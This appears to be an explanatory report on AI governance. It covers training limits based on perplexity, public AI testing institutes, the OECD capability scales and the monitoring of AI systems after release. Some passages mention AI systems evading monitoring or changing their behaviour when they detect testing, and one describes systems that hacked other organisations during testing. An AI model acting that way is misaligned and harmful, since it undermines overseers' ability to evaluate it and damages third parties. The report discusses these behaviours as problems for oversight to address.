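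In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare models by a more precise number, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The usual calculation starts with the *loss*, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39, and at 3/4 the loss is 0.29. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower numbers are better for both. He suggests that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

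Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of intelligence. He quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who thinks it is a much better measure than computation alone because so much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently.

Companies would first have to calculate perplexity in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 600, but one divides it into 600 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score, provided they used the same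 document.

Even a fair calculation would miss much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
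|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended.

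His company has an interest in the choice because Anthropic's models have a lower perplexity per token, so a crude limit would probably restrict them sooner than OpenAI's. But his comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 involves only OpenAI's models, and anyone can check their abilities with other tests.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The effect on research is closest to what Amodei wants to limit, but it is very hard to measure. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate the speedup in progress there.

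### What a wrongly triggered wait would cost

An imprecise trigger matters less if mistakes do little harm. Suppose a company's current model makes its research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a new model would make it 2.0 times as fast. If the company keeps using the old model during a 60-day wait, it does the equivalent of 108 days of unaided research instead of 120. The missing 12 days' worth takes six days at the new speed, so the wait delays the company's research by about six days.

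If the new model would instead raise research speed from 2 to 4 times, the same wait delays research by 30 days. The delay is long when the new model is a big improvement and short when it isn't, so a government could set a low trigger and accept some unnecessary waits with little damage to research. The calculation leaves out any commercial harm, and it assumes everyone obeys the rule and only research speed is affected.

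A short delay to research may still be valuable if evaluators use the time. The laboratory sessions in the Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, so even 60 days would be too short to repeat it from scratch. Fourteen days would be enough for question sets and brief trials. Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate because, by his calculation, it would give humanity less than three extra months over six generations of models. He thinks companies that fear catastrophe should stop unconditionally. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

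### Who benefits from the rules

Other critics suspect that Amodei's rules would serve Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his support for regulation has drawn this charge.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He was responding to Amodei's September essay, which appeared when Anthropic was preparing to go public and was, in his view, winning the race. A slower race would hurt the leader less than it would hurt the companies trying to catch up.

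Compliance costs can protect large companies too. A required $5 million test would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Amodei's plan largely avoids this problem by covering only companies at or near the frontier, but those companies include Anthropic's closest rivals.

How the law measures capability would determine which companies have to wait. If the waiting period applied only to models that surpass every existing model, the leader would have to wait while a follower could catch up freely. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, a follower that made a large jump would have to wait even if it only matched the leader. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could mean either, so the definition could affect competition more than the length of the waiting period.

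Some of Amodei's positions are hard to explain as regulatory capture. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing a federal law that would broadly prevent states from passing stricter rules, and opposing protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. A company seeking protection would usually want both. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial" in a race this close.

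Anthropic is still not a suitable judge of when its own rule applies. Its recent charts include three unreleased models that it finished between August and November 2026. Outsiders can't test them, so only Anthropic can currently tell whether each one advanced the frontier enough to begin a wait. The capture objection is strongest here, and a regulator could answer much of it by doing the measurement itself.

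### How much evidence should come first?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should follow scientific evidence and help produce it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms after release, protect outside researchers who look for faults, and require companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

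One argument for this approach is that when lawmakers guess at the risk and get it wrong, their rule imposes burdens without preventing harm, and it may be hard to repeal. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that lawmakers in two states may have chosen a number that excludes some of the models they most wanted to cover.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a demand for strong evidence can become a reason to do nothing. They cite tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies disclose it selectively and some effects are much easier to measure than others. A government that waits for strong evidence will tend to act first on harms that are easy to count, and may not address those that are hard to measure until they have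 already happened.

Supporters of evidence-based policy can reply that a low standard of proof would let almost any fear justify a restriction. In the worked example, an official who assumed a high enough prior or a harmful enough miss could restrict every model, whatever the tests found. Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. These goals overlap heavily with Bommasani and colleagues' proposals. Both groups can support rules on disclosure and independent research now, because these rules are fairly cheap and remain useful even if a feared risk turns out to be small.

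The harder disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof until that evidence arrives. An "evidence-based" policy can be strict or permissive depending on the answer. For medical devices in the United States, the burden falls on the manufacturer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but none that used generative AI. The lack of generative AI devices may have protected patients from unsafe products or denied them useful ones. For most general-purpose AI, a company can release a model unless the government has grounds to stop it, so a high standard of evidence favours release.

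Disclosure may also become less useful as models improve. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and suggests that publishing a system's workings helps with simple tools, such as those that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, but helps less with a model that detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. He rated the six cases by himself and offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. If he is right, the evidence that both groups want to collect will be least reliable for the most capable models, and waiting for it will be riskier.

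A government can limit the damage from a wrong decision by scheduling a review. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. McCandlish's figures are a reason to examine the 10²⁶ threshold in the first review.

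## Public bodies that test AI systems and interpret the results

A yearly review of a legal threshold needs evidence about current models, and governments still get most of that evidence from AI companies. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build the capacity to collect this evidence themselves.

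### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark distinguished *measurement*, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from *monitoring*, which means repeating a measurement over time. They wanted governments to do both, for AI systems already in use and for AI research.

They illustrate the first part with face recognition. In 2018, the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from five companies, including IBM and Microsoft, worked less consistently for people of some genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. The following year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Both audits were occasional, whereas a government that tested continuously would also notice if a later update reintroduced an old fault.

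Governments would monitor research by tracking publications, benchmark results, datasets and computing power. These can give warning years before a product reaches the market. For example, if work on AI for cyberattacks were growing much faster than work on defence, a government could put more money into defence.

Whittlestone and Clark thought that outside researchers could do some of this work but that governments should set the questions and keep the core data. They worried that a government might create a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials who make decisions. To avoid this, they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a clear policy need.

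Under their proposal, governments would test only what any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to company information. That was enough for face recognition, and it made the plan easier for companies, including Clark's employer, to accept. This approach is too narrow now that companies use their most capable models internally for months before anyone can buy them.

### How the predictions turned out

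Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not adopt their plan. Several governments have since adopted parts of it, so events up to 2026 are only a rough test of the predictions.

The proposal predicted that companies would know more and more that governments did not, and that the resulting surprises would lead to hurried, imprecise laws. The information gap has widened where it matters most, since outsiders can't test the models that companies keep for themselves. But some governments now test models before release, which is more access than the proposal asked for. The prediction about laws is harder to judge, because even if the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in California's and New York's laws is imprecise, that doesn't show that legislators hurried.

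They also expected companies to release harmful technology that governments had no tools to deal with. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes incidents from the summer of 2026 in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked other organisations during testing. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, so a government that relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned of the breach late.

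The last prediction, that private interests would fill the gap with measurements that suited them, has partly come true. Mercor sells expert labour and builds tests of professional work, and several leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on managing AI risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading AI companies, that would test models the companies volunteer up to thirty days before release. However, non-profits such as METR do much of the best-known testing, and they fit the prediction less well.

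### Three public testing bodies

The United Kingdom has the most developed testing body, the AI Security Institute. It began after Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and a technical staff of more than 100. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, nearly two years' funding at the existing rate.

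The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal effort in 2023, writes that its consortium of more than 200 organisations worked well, but the small evaluation team lacked the money and access to work inside the leading AI companies. He thinks that problem remains. CAISI now has voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. A classified benchmark of cyber ability determines which models the framework covers.

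The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

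| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to require a test | No | No | Yes, for models the AI Act covers |
| Route to access | Agreements with companies | Voluntary arrangements with five companies | Requests backed by fines |
| Openness | Publishes research and free testing software | Uses a classified benchmark for cyber ability | Oversees a public code of practice for developers |

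The UK's AI Security Institute has published the clearest examples of tests that go beyond well-defined questions. In October 2026, it reported testing whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited information, such as a published paper. Papers leave out many details that their authors take for granted, which Collins would call relational tacit knowledge. If an agent can fill in those details, restricting access to the original tool gives less protection than it seems to.

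According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, the institute's December 2025 report found that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Active Site's trial in summer 2025 detected no increase in the number of novices who finished its core tasks. Both findings could be right if AI helps with some kinds of laboratory work and not others, or if the novices had different amounts of support. Officials cannot tell from the entry's one-sentence summary how much AI helped.

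CAISI and the AI Office appear to have published few, if any, comparable tests. But the EU's code of practice lists human uplift studies among the methods developers can use, so the AI Office may receive such evidence without running the experiments itself.

### When access depends on goodwill

The UK institute can lose access to models quickly, as events in September 2026 showed. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that the government replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

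Later that month, the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from the British testers. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they’re American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

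On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its pre-release access to models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The interruption was short, but neither the institute's budget nor its expertise could have prevented it.

A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. That would help with released models but would do little about a model that a company uses only in California. Europe's law is similarly limited because it mainly applies to models that developers place on the European market. A company can also give a regulator all the access the law demands without mentioning which of its tests the staff distrust, so even a regulator with strong powers benefits from good relations with the people it regulates.

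### What a network can add

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to link public bodies that test AI systems. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with such an institute, including India and Singapore. Korea and Singapore recently finished joint tests of whether AI agents leak data. These tests come closer to measuring contextual capability than most benchmarks do, because whether an agent may share a record can depend on who is asking and what authority they have.

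A network can also make expensive experiments more informative. Active Site's laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. If three institutes ran the same trial with similar participants and pooled the results, random error would shrink by a factor of √3, and the chance of detecting that effect would rise to about 80%. At Righetti's figure of $1.9 million per trial, the three trials would cost about $6 million in total, which three governments could manage more easily than a small institute acting alone.

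The White House's request exposed a limit to this cooperation. Institutes can share methods and results freely, but the country where the developers are based has more influence over who receives the models. Institutes elsewhere could still agree to run the same test on the day a model is released, which would give them comparable results quickly.

### The OECD's nine scales

Testing bodies mostly produce scores, which a minister may not know how to use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to describe AI in terms that non-specialists already understand. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine domains of human ability, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, and level 5 describes AI that can do everything people can do in that domain.

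The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts wrote the scales. They used formal tests where these existed and their own judgement otherwise. Another 25 researchers then reviewed the work. A rating is the highest level at which AI in general performs reliably, so a particular product may fall short of it.

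The table gives the ratings, which describe AI as of November 2024, and an OECD example for the next level up.

| Domain | Rating | Example from the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Dialogue that depends on context, in many languages |
| Social interaction | 2 | Managing simple group dynamics |
| Problem solving | 2 | Exam questions written in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | A wedding speech that is funny, personal and appropriate |
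| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Working out whether a form has all its attachments, and whom to ask |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning on the job while helping an elderly person at home |
| Vision | 3 | Guiding a robot through varied kitchen tasks |
| Manipulation | 2 | Setting a table for a meal |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | A hospital robot that both cleans and carries supplies |

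The problem-solving rating is for older, rule-based systems such as logistics planners. Language models could understand problems written in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the experts thought they were brittle and could handle only level 1 problems. That judgement is now out of date, at least for mathematics. By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can check.

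Some of the examples are also dated. The OECD illustrates level 5 of metacognition with an assistant that has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar and email it to a man called Jason. Many agents could probably do this in 2026, though the written description of level 5 requires much more, including deciding when to delegate or abandon a long task.

### Matching the levels to a job

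The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* sets out how to compare AI's capability levels with those an occupation requires. It starts with O*NET, a US database of about 900 occupations and their tasks. Experts on each job would judge what level a sample of tasks requires on each scale, and statistical methods would extend those judgements to the rest. Subtracting AI's current level from the required level gives the gap.

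The OECD uses teaching as a worked example. One of a teacher's tasks in O*NET is to adapt methods and materials to students' different needs and interests. The OECD tentatively rates this task at level 5 for language, because the teacher has to give clear instructions and feedback to children of different abilities and backgrounds. It also rates the task at level 5 for social interaction, because the teacher has to notice and respond to emotional cues while keeping the class motivated, and at level 4 for problem solving, because the teacher has to work out what is stopping a child from understanding.

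| Domain | Level the task requires | AI's rating, November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

An education ministry could read this as a reason to expect AI to take over some explanation and feedback before classroom management. The OECD suggests that teachers, training providers and AI experts respond to a small gap by discussing whether society wants AI to do the task at all, whether a suitable system exists, and how teachers would need to adjust.

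In May 2026, the OECD extended the method to whole occupations with an index of the gap across all nine domains. *The OECD AI exposure measure* treats a smaller gap as a sign that AI could affect the occupation more. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports an index of 0.8 for office and administrative support, the lowest of any major group, and 5.8 for educational instruction. Billing clerks and bookkeepers score at or near zero.

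A gap near zero can still overstate what AI can do in a particular office, because the scales leave out much of the organisational difficulty that Barres and colleagues found missing from benchmarks. But if the index still relies on the 2024 ratings, it will understate how close AI now is to a teacher's abilities.

### What expert ratings gain and lose

A described level means more to most officials than a benchmark score. An official who reads that AI can't yet manage simple group dynamics can picture what would go wrong in a classroom, which is hard to do from a score of 71% on a social reasoning test. Experts can also rate abilities that have no good test, and human abilities change so slowly that the scales can stay the same for years. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, which is more precise than most definitions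 of that term.

The OECD's method is slow and took five years to develop. In METR's January 2026 analysis, its time horizon measure doubled about every 131 days. At that rate, it would grow nearly fifty-fold in the two years after the experts finished their ratings. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but in June its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured the new exposure measure and no new ratings.

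Another concern is that a second panel might choose different levels. The evidence also varies greatly between domains. Vision and creativity are both rated 3, but the rating for vision is based on much more. For vision, the experts examined 120 applications and found that half were at level 2 and only three at level 4. They also surveyed computer scientists and asked ChatGPT for its opinion of 32 visual abilities. For creativity, they had no comprehensive benchmark and relied on examples.

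The steps between levels are also unequal. Moving from level 3 to level 4 may be far harder in manipulation than in language, so two jobs with the same total gap could differ greatly in how close they are to automation.

The OECD could measure the disagreement by having a second panel rate the same systems without seeing the original answers, and publishing how often the two panels agreed. It plans a monthly survey of experts, which would be faster than convening a full panel. It also hopes to start developing tests in 2027 for levels that have none. Until then, the indicators are better for explaining which human abilities matter in a job than for judging what this year's models can do.

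### Secret questions, public methods

Proposals for better testing must deal with a conflict between fairness and local relevance. The five-step roadmap recommends balancing standard tests with ones suited to different languages, cultures and uses. It also calls for testing throughout a system's life, qualified examiners, separate tests for developers and the organisations that use their models, and a process that includes views from many countries. The roadmap doesn't settle who should pay, who should have authority over the tests, or what to do when a standard test and a local one disagree.

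One answer to the last problem is to report both results. A country buying a system to help with benefit claims could compare suppliers on a common set of cases, then test the best two on its own past claims. The common test would show which system was stronger in general, and the local test would show whether each finalist applied that country's rules correctly.

Esposito and Zhang propose a protected pool of questions that test designers keep adding to. They argue that publishing the questions ruins a test, while publishing the procedure makes it more trustworthy. A public body could therefore explain how it chose its question writers, how it scored the answers and how many attempts it allowed, but keep the live questions secret.

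Secrecy is hard to maintain even so. Unless a testing body runs the model on its own computers, the questions pass through the developer's servers. Suppose the pool has *N* questions, and each test uses a random *n* of them. After *k* tests, a developer that kept every question would expect to have this share of the pool:

*share seen = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k*

If each test draws 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000, ten tests would reveal about 65% of the pool. The tester could use each question only once, but ten tests a year would then require 1,000 new questions. If each question took an expert ten hours to prepare, that would be full-time work for about five people, which a body the size of the UK institute could staff. If each item were instead a task that relied heavily on judgement and took 100 hours to prepare, the same schedule would need nearly fifty people. Protected pools are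 therefore most practical for the short questions that testers already handle best.

Secret tests can also contain mistakes that nobody outside the testing body will find. Publishing the retired questions would let outsiders check them for errors and judge whether the question pool was fair.

Taylor wants CAISI to publish standard tests alongside its classified ones, beginning with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of AI-made material. Federal agencies could then ask suppliers what they had checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. NIST has run a similar scheme for cryptographic products since 1995, and Taylor credits it with creating a market for trustworthy ones. He now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, so he may have a commercial interest in what the government requires.

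To people who fear that public tests would help attackers, Taylor replies that cryptographers publish their algorithms and are safer for it. The comparison is limited because a published algorithm stays secure through its secret key, and in an AI test the questions must stay secret in the same way. His proposal is strongest if the method, the scoring and a set of practice questions are public, and the real test questions come from Esposito and Zhang's protected pool.

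Taylor also wants the tests to include formal checks, in which a computer verifies each step of the reasoning. These work very well for mathematics but would be much less useful for deciding whether a chatbot gave a frightened child a good answer, and child safety is one of the areas where he wants to start. A testing programme built around what a computer can prove could leave work that depends on judgement as poorly measured as it is now.

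Taylor's other recommendation, that public evaluators work alongside the teams that build the models, would do more to close the gap. He compares current AI testing to a chip factory that inspects only finished wafers and so can't tell which step ruined them. Working with the developers would give evaluators something close to an employee's view, which no question set can supply.

### Staff, money and independence

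To place evaluators inside companies, public bodies would have to recruit people whom the companies also want to hire. The UK institute has recruited well so far. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people know where a company's tests are weak, but they may also hope to return to the industry or know the staff whose work they are evaluating. A public body can reduce the risk of bias by publishing its staff's financial interests and giving each evaluation to people with no recent ties to the company.

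Even a well-staffed institute may not keep up with AI. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Leung says the speed of the technology compared with that of governments keeps her awake.

AI companies can also gain influence over public bodies by funding them. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice the public money announced for the lab, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. A lab that relies on donated models could find it awkward to publish damaging findings about them, particularly if the supplier can withdraw the credits. Hassabis's proposed standards body would have a similar problem, because its whole budget would come from AI companies.

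Test results may go unused even when the public pays for them. In September 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute sits within a government department and works mainly for ministers, so one slow reply is weak evidence of the isolation that Whittlestone and Clark feared. But members of parliament vote on AI laws, so they need to be able to question the people who do the testing.

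### The risk of an official all-clear

People may trust a government's result more than a company's, which makes an official mistake more dangerous. In July 2026, the UK institute warned that low-budget evaluations can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

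The government sometimes describes the institute's work as if it could establish what AI systems can't do as reliably as what they can. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), for example, promises an authoritative picture of what leading AI systems "can and cannot currently do". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, which is good evidence of an ability that grew quickly. When a model fails a task, however, that is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

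Suppose an institute gives a model 50 independent attempts at a difficult attack and it fails every time. A model that succeeds in 5.8% of attempts would fail all 50 about one time in twenty, so the test can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who made another 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The institute would therefore overstate the result if it wrote in a press release that the model can't carry out the attack. If it published the number of attempts, the computing budget and the 5.8% upper limit, officials could see how much risk the result doesn't rule out.

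## Monitoring AI systems after release

Once a company releases a model, users try it far more times, on far more kinds of work, than any testing institute could afford to. They also use it in the real working conditions that tests leave out. For example, a ministry that has an AI system draft its replies to the public gives the system real letters, the ministry's case files and staff who reject bad drafts. After a few months, the staff may know whether the system can meet the ministry's unwritten standards.

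Real use also exposes rare faults. If the system makes a serious mistake in one letter out of every 10,000, a test of 1,000 letters would miss it about 90% of the time. If the ministry sends 50,000 letters a month, about five will contain the mistake, but the ministry will find out only if somebody notices.

Using an AI system sometimes reveals a limit that nobody had thought to test. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the week, so human attention became the bottleneck, which a benchmark that scores one piece of work at a time can't detect.

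Evidence from monitoring AI systems after release arrives late because organisations have to buy the model, change their routines and then wait for results. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loans may replace the model before learning which borrowers default.

### The NIST study

In March 2026, CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study of how organisations monitor AI systems in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one each for federal officials (33 people), outside experts (26) and NIST's AI Consortium (157). They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments into six kinds of monitoring.

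| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | One of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare against are often late, costly or missing |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Records are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether people find the system clear and its work good | Organisations know little about who uses it and why |
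| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it | A system may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Rules vary between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people in general | A harm may be spread too thinly for any one person to notice |

Contextual capability and judgement would mostly be assessed by monitoring human factors, such as how often co-workers correct or ignore the system's work. A larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature concerned this kind of monitoring, and Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected it. It is also difficult to do. One participant expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. Another described waiting months for permission to run studies involving people, even studies exempt from full ethical review.

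Some problems affect all six kinds. Participants said there were no agreed standards for what to measure or how to respond when a measurement looks wrong. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and one participant thought current monitoring relied too much on news coverage. Developers often can't see how customers use their models, and customers can't inspect the models' internals. Employers may not know which AI systems their staff use on personal accounts. Nobody has settled who should do the monitoring or pay for it.

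The study collects expert opinion, so it can't show how well any monitoring method works. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The number of comments on a subject shows what participants wanted to discuss, which may not be what causes the most harm. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before most of the agents that companies now use were released. Rao and colleagues deliberately left out wider measures, such as how many firms have adopted AI, so those have to come from other sources.

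### Reports of serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor "high-risk" systems after selling them. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity. An incident can be serious without physical injury. AI CERTs, a certification company, gives the example of biased credit scoring that systematically excludes certain groups.

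The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The duty to report under Article 73 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect until the postponed rules apply, because they include the ones that define a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which the amendment did not postpone.

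Even after 2027, the reports will leave out many older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The amendment strengthens the AI Office. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office usually supervises that system and receives its incident reports. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. Inspectors with these powers could learn much more about how a system behaves where it is used than from a form.

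National authorities are less prepared. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities, according to the news site Forkast. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for incidents in September 2025. It has until September 2027 to publish guidance on companies' monitoring plans, with an optional template. Making the template optional lets companies fit their plans to their products, but regulators will find it harder to compare data across companies.

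Incident reports are most useful for severe harm with an obvious cause. They are much weaker evidence of how common a fault is, because they rarely show how often people used the system without trouble. A rise in reports could mean that the system has got worse, that more people use it, or that companies have become more willing to report.

Monitoring that relies on individual reports misses harm that no individual can see. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified men and 22% of qualified women, no applicant can tell from her own rejection that the rates differ. An investigator would need data on about 6,500 qualified applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

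An AI system that succeeds at work nobody thought it could do causes no incident, so a regulator that relies on incident reports will learn about AI's failures but not about abilities that tests missed. A public agency could correct for this at little expense by asking its staff to log surprising successes as well.

### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic publishes some of this in its Economic Index, which uses automated classifiers to sort conversations and reports only the totals. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each used a single week. In its chat and office products, 93% of conversations produced an output that a classifier could identify, most often an explanation or a document.

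In the June data, how much people delegated to the AI depended on the product. When people wrote blog posts in the chat and office products, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for longer independent work, the median session for similar requests had one human prompt. Claude Code sessions use the strongest models more often, but when Anthropic compared sessions with the same model, Claude Code users still left more decisions to the AI. An official who saw only the chat data might conclude that the model needed constant help.

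A company's usage data cover only its own customers and usually don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic can see that Claude drafted a contract, but not whether a lawyer threw it away. To estimate success, Anthropic has Claude answer a standard set of questions about each conversation, so the estimate may miss the same errors Claude missed while doing the work.

The results also reflect both the model's ability and the user's skill. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in the March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same types of task with the same model. A country's success rate may therefore rise only because its users have had more practice.

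Outsiders can't easily check how AI systems are used after release. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use. In a pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data for them, and the groups analysed the results independently. This lets outsiders ask questions the company hadn't chosen, but they still have to trust its sampling and classifiers.

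Anthropic also surveys its users, and it linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people use Claude. Respondents estimated what share of their work AI could do alone, and those with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement and awareness of context.

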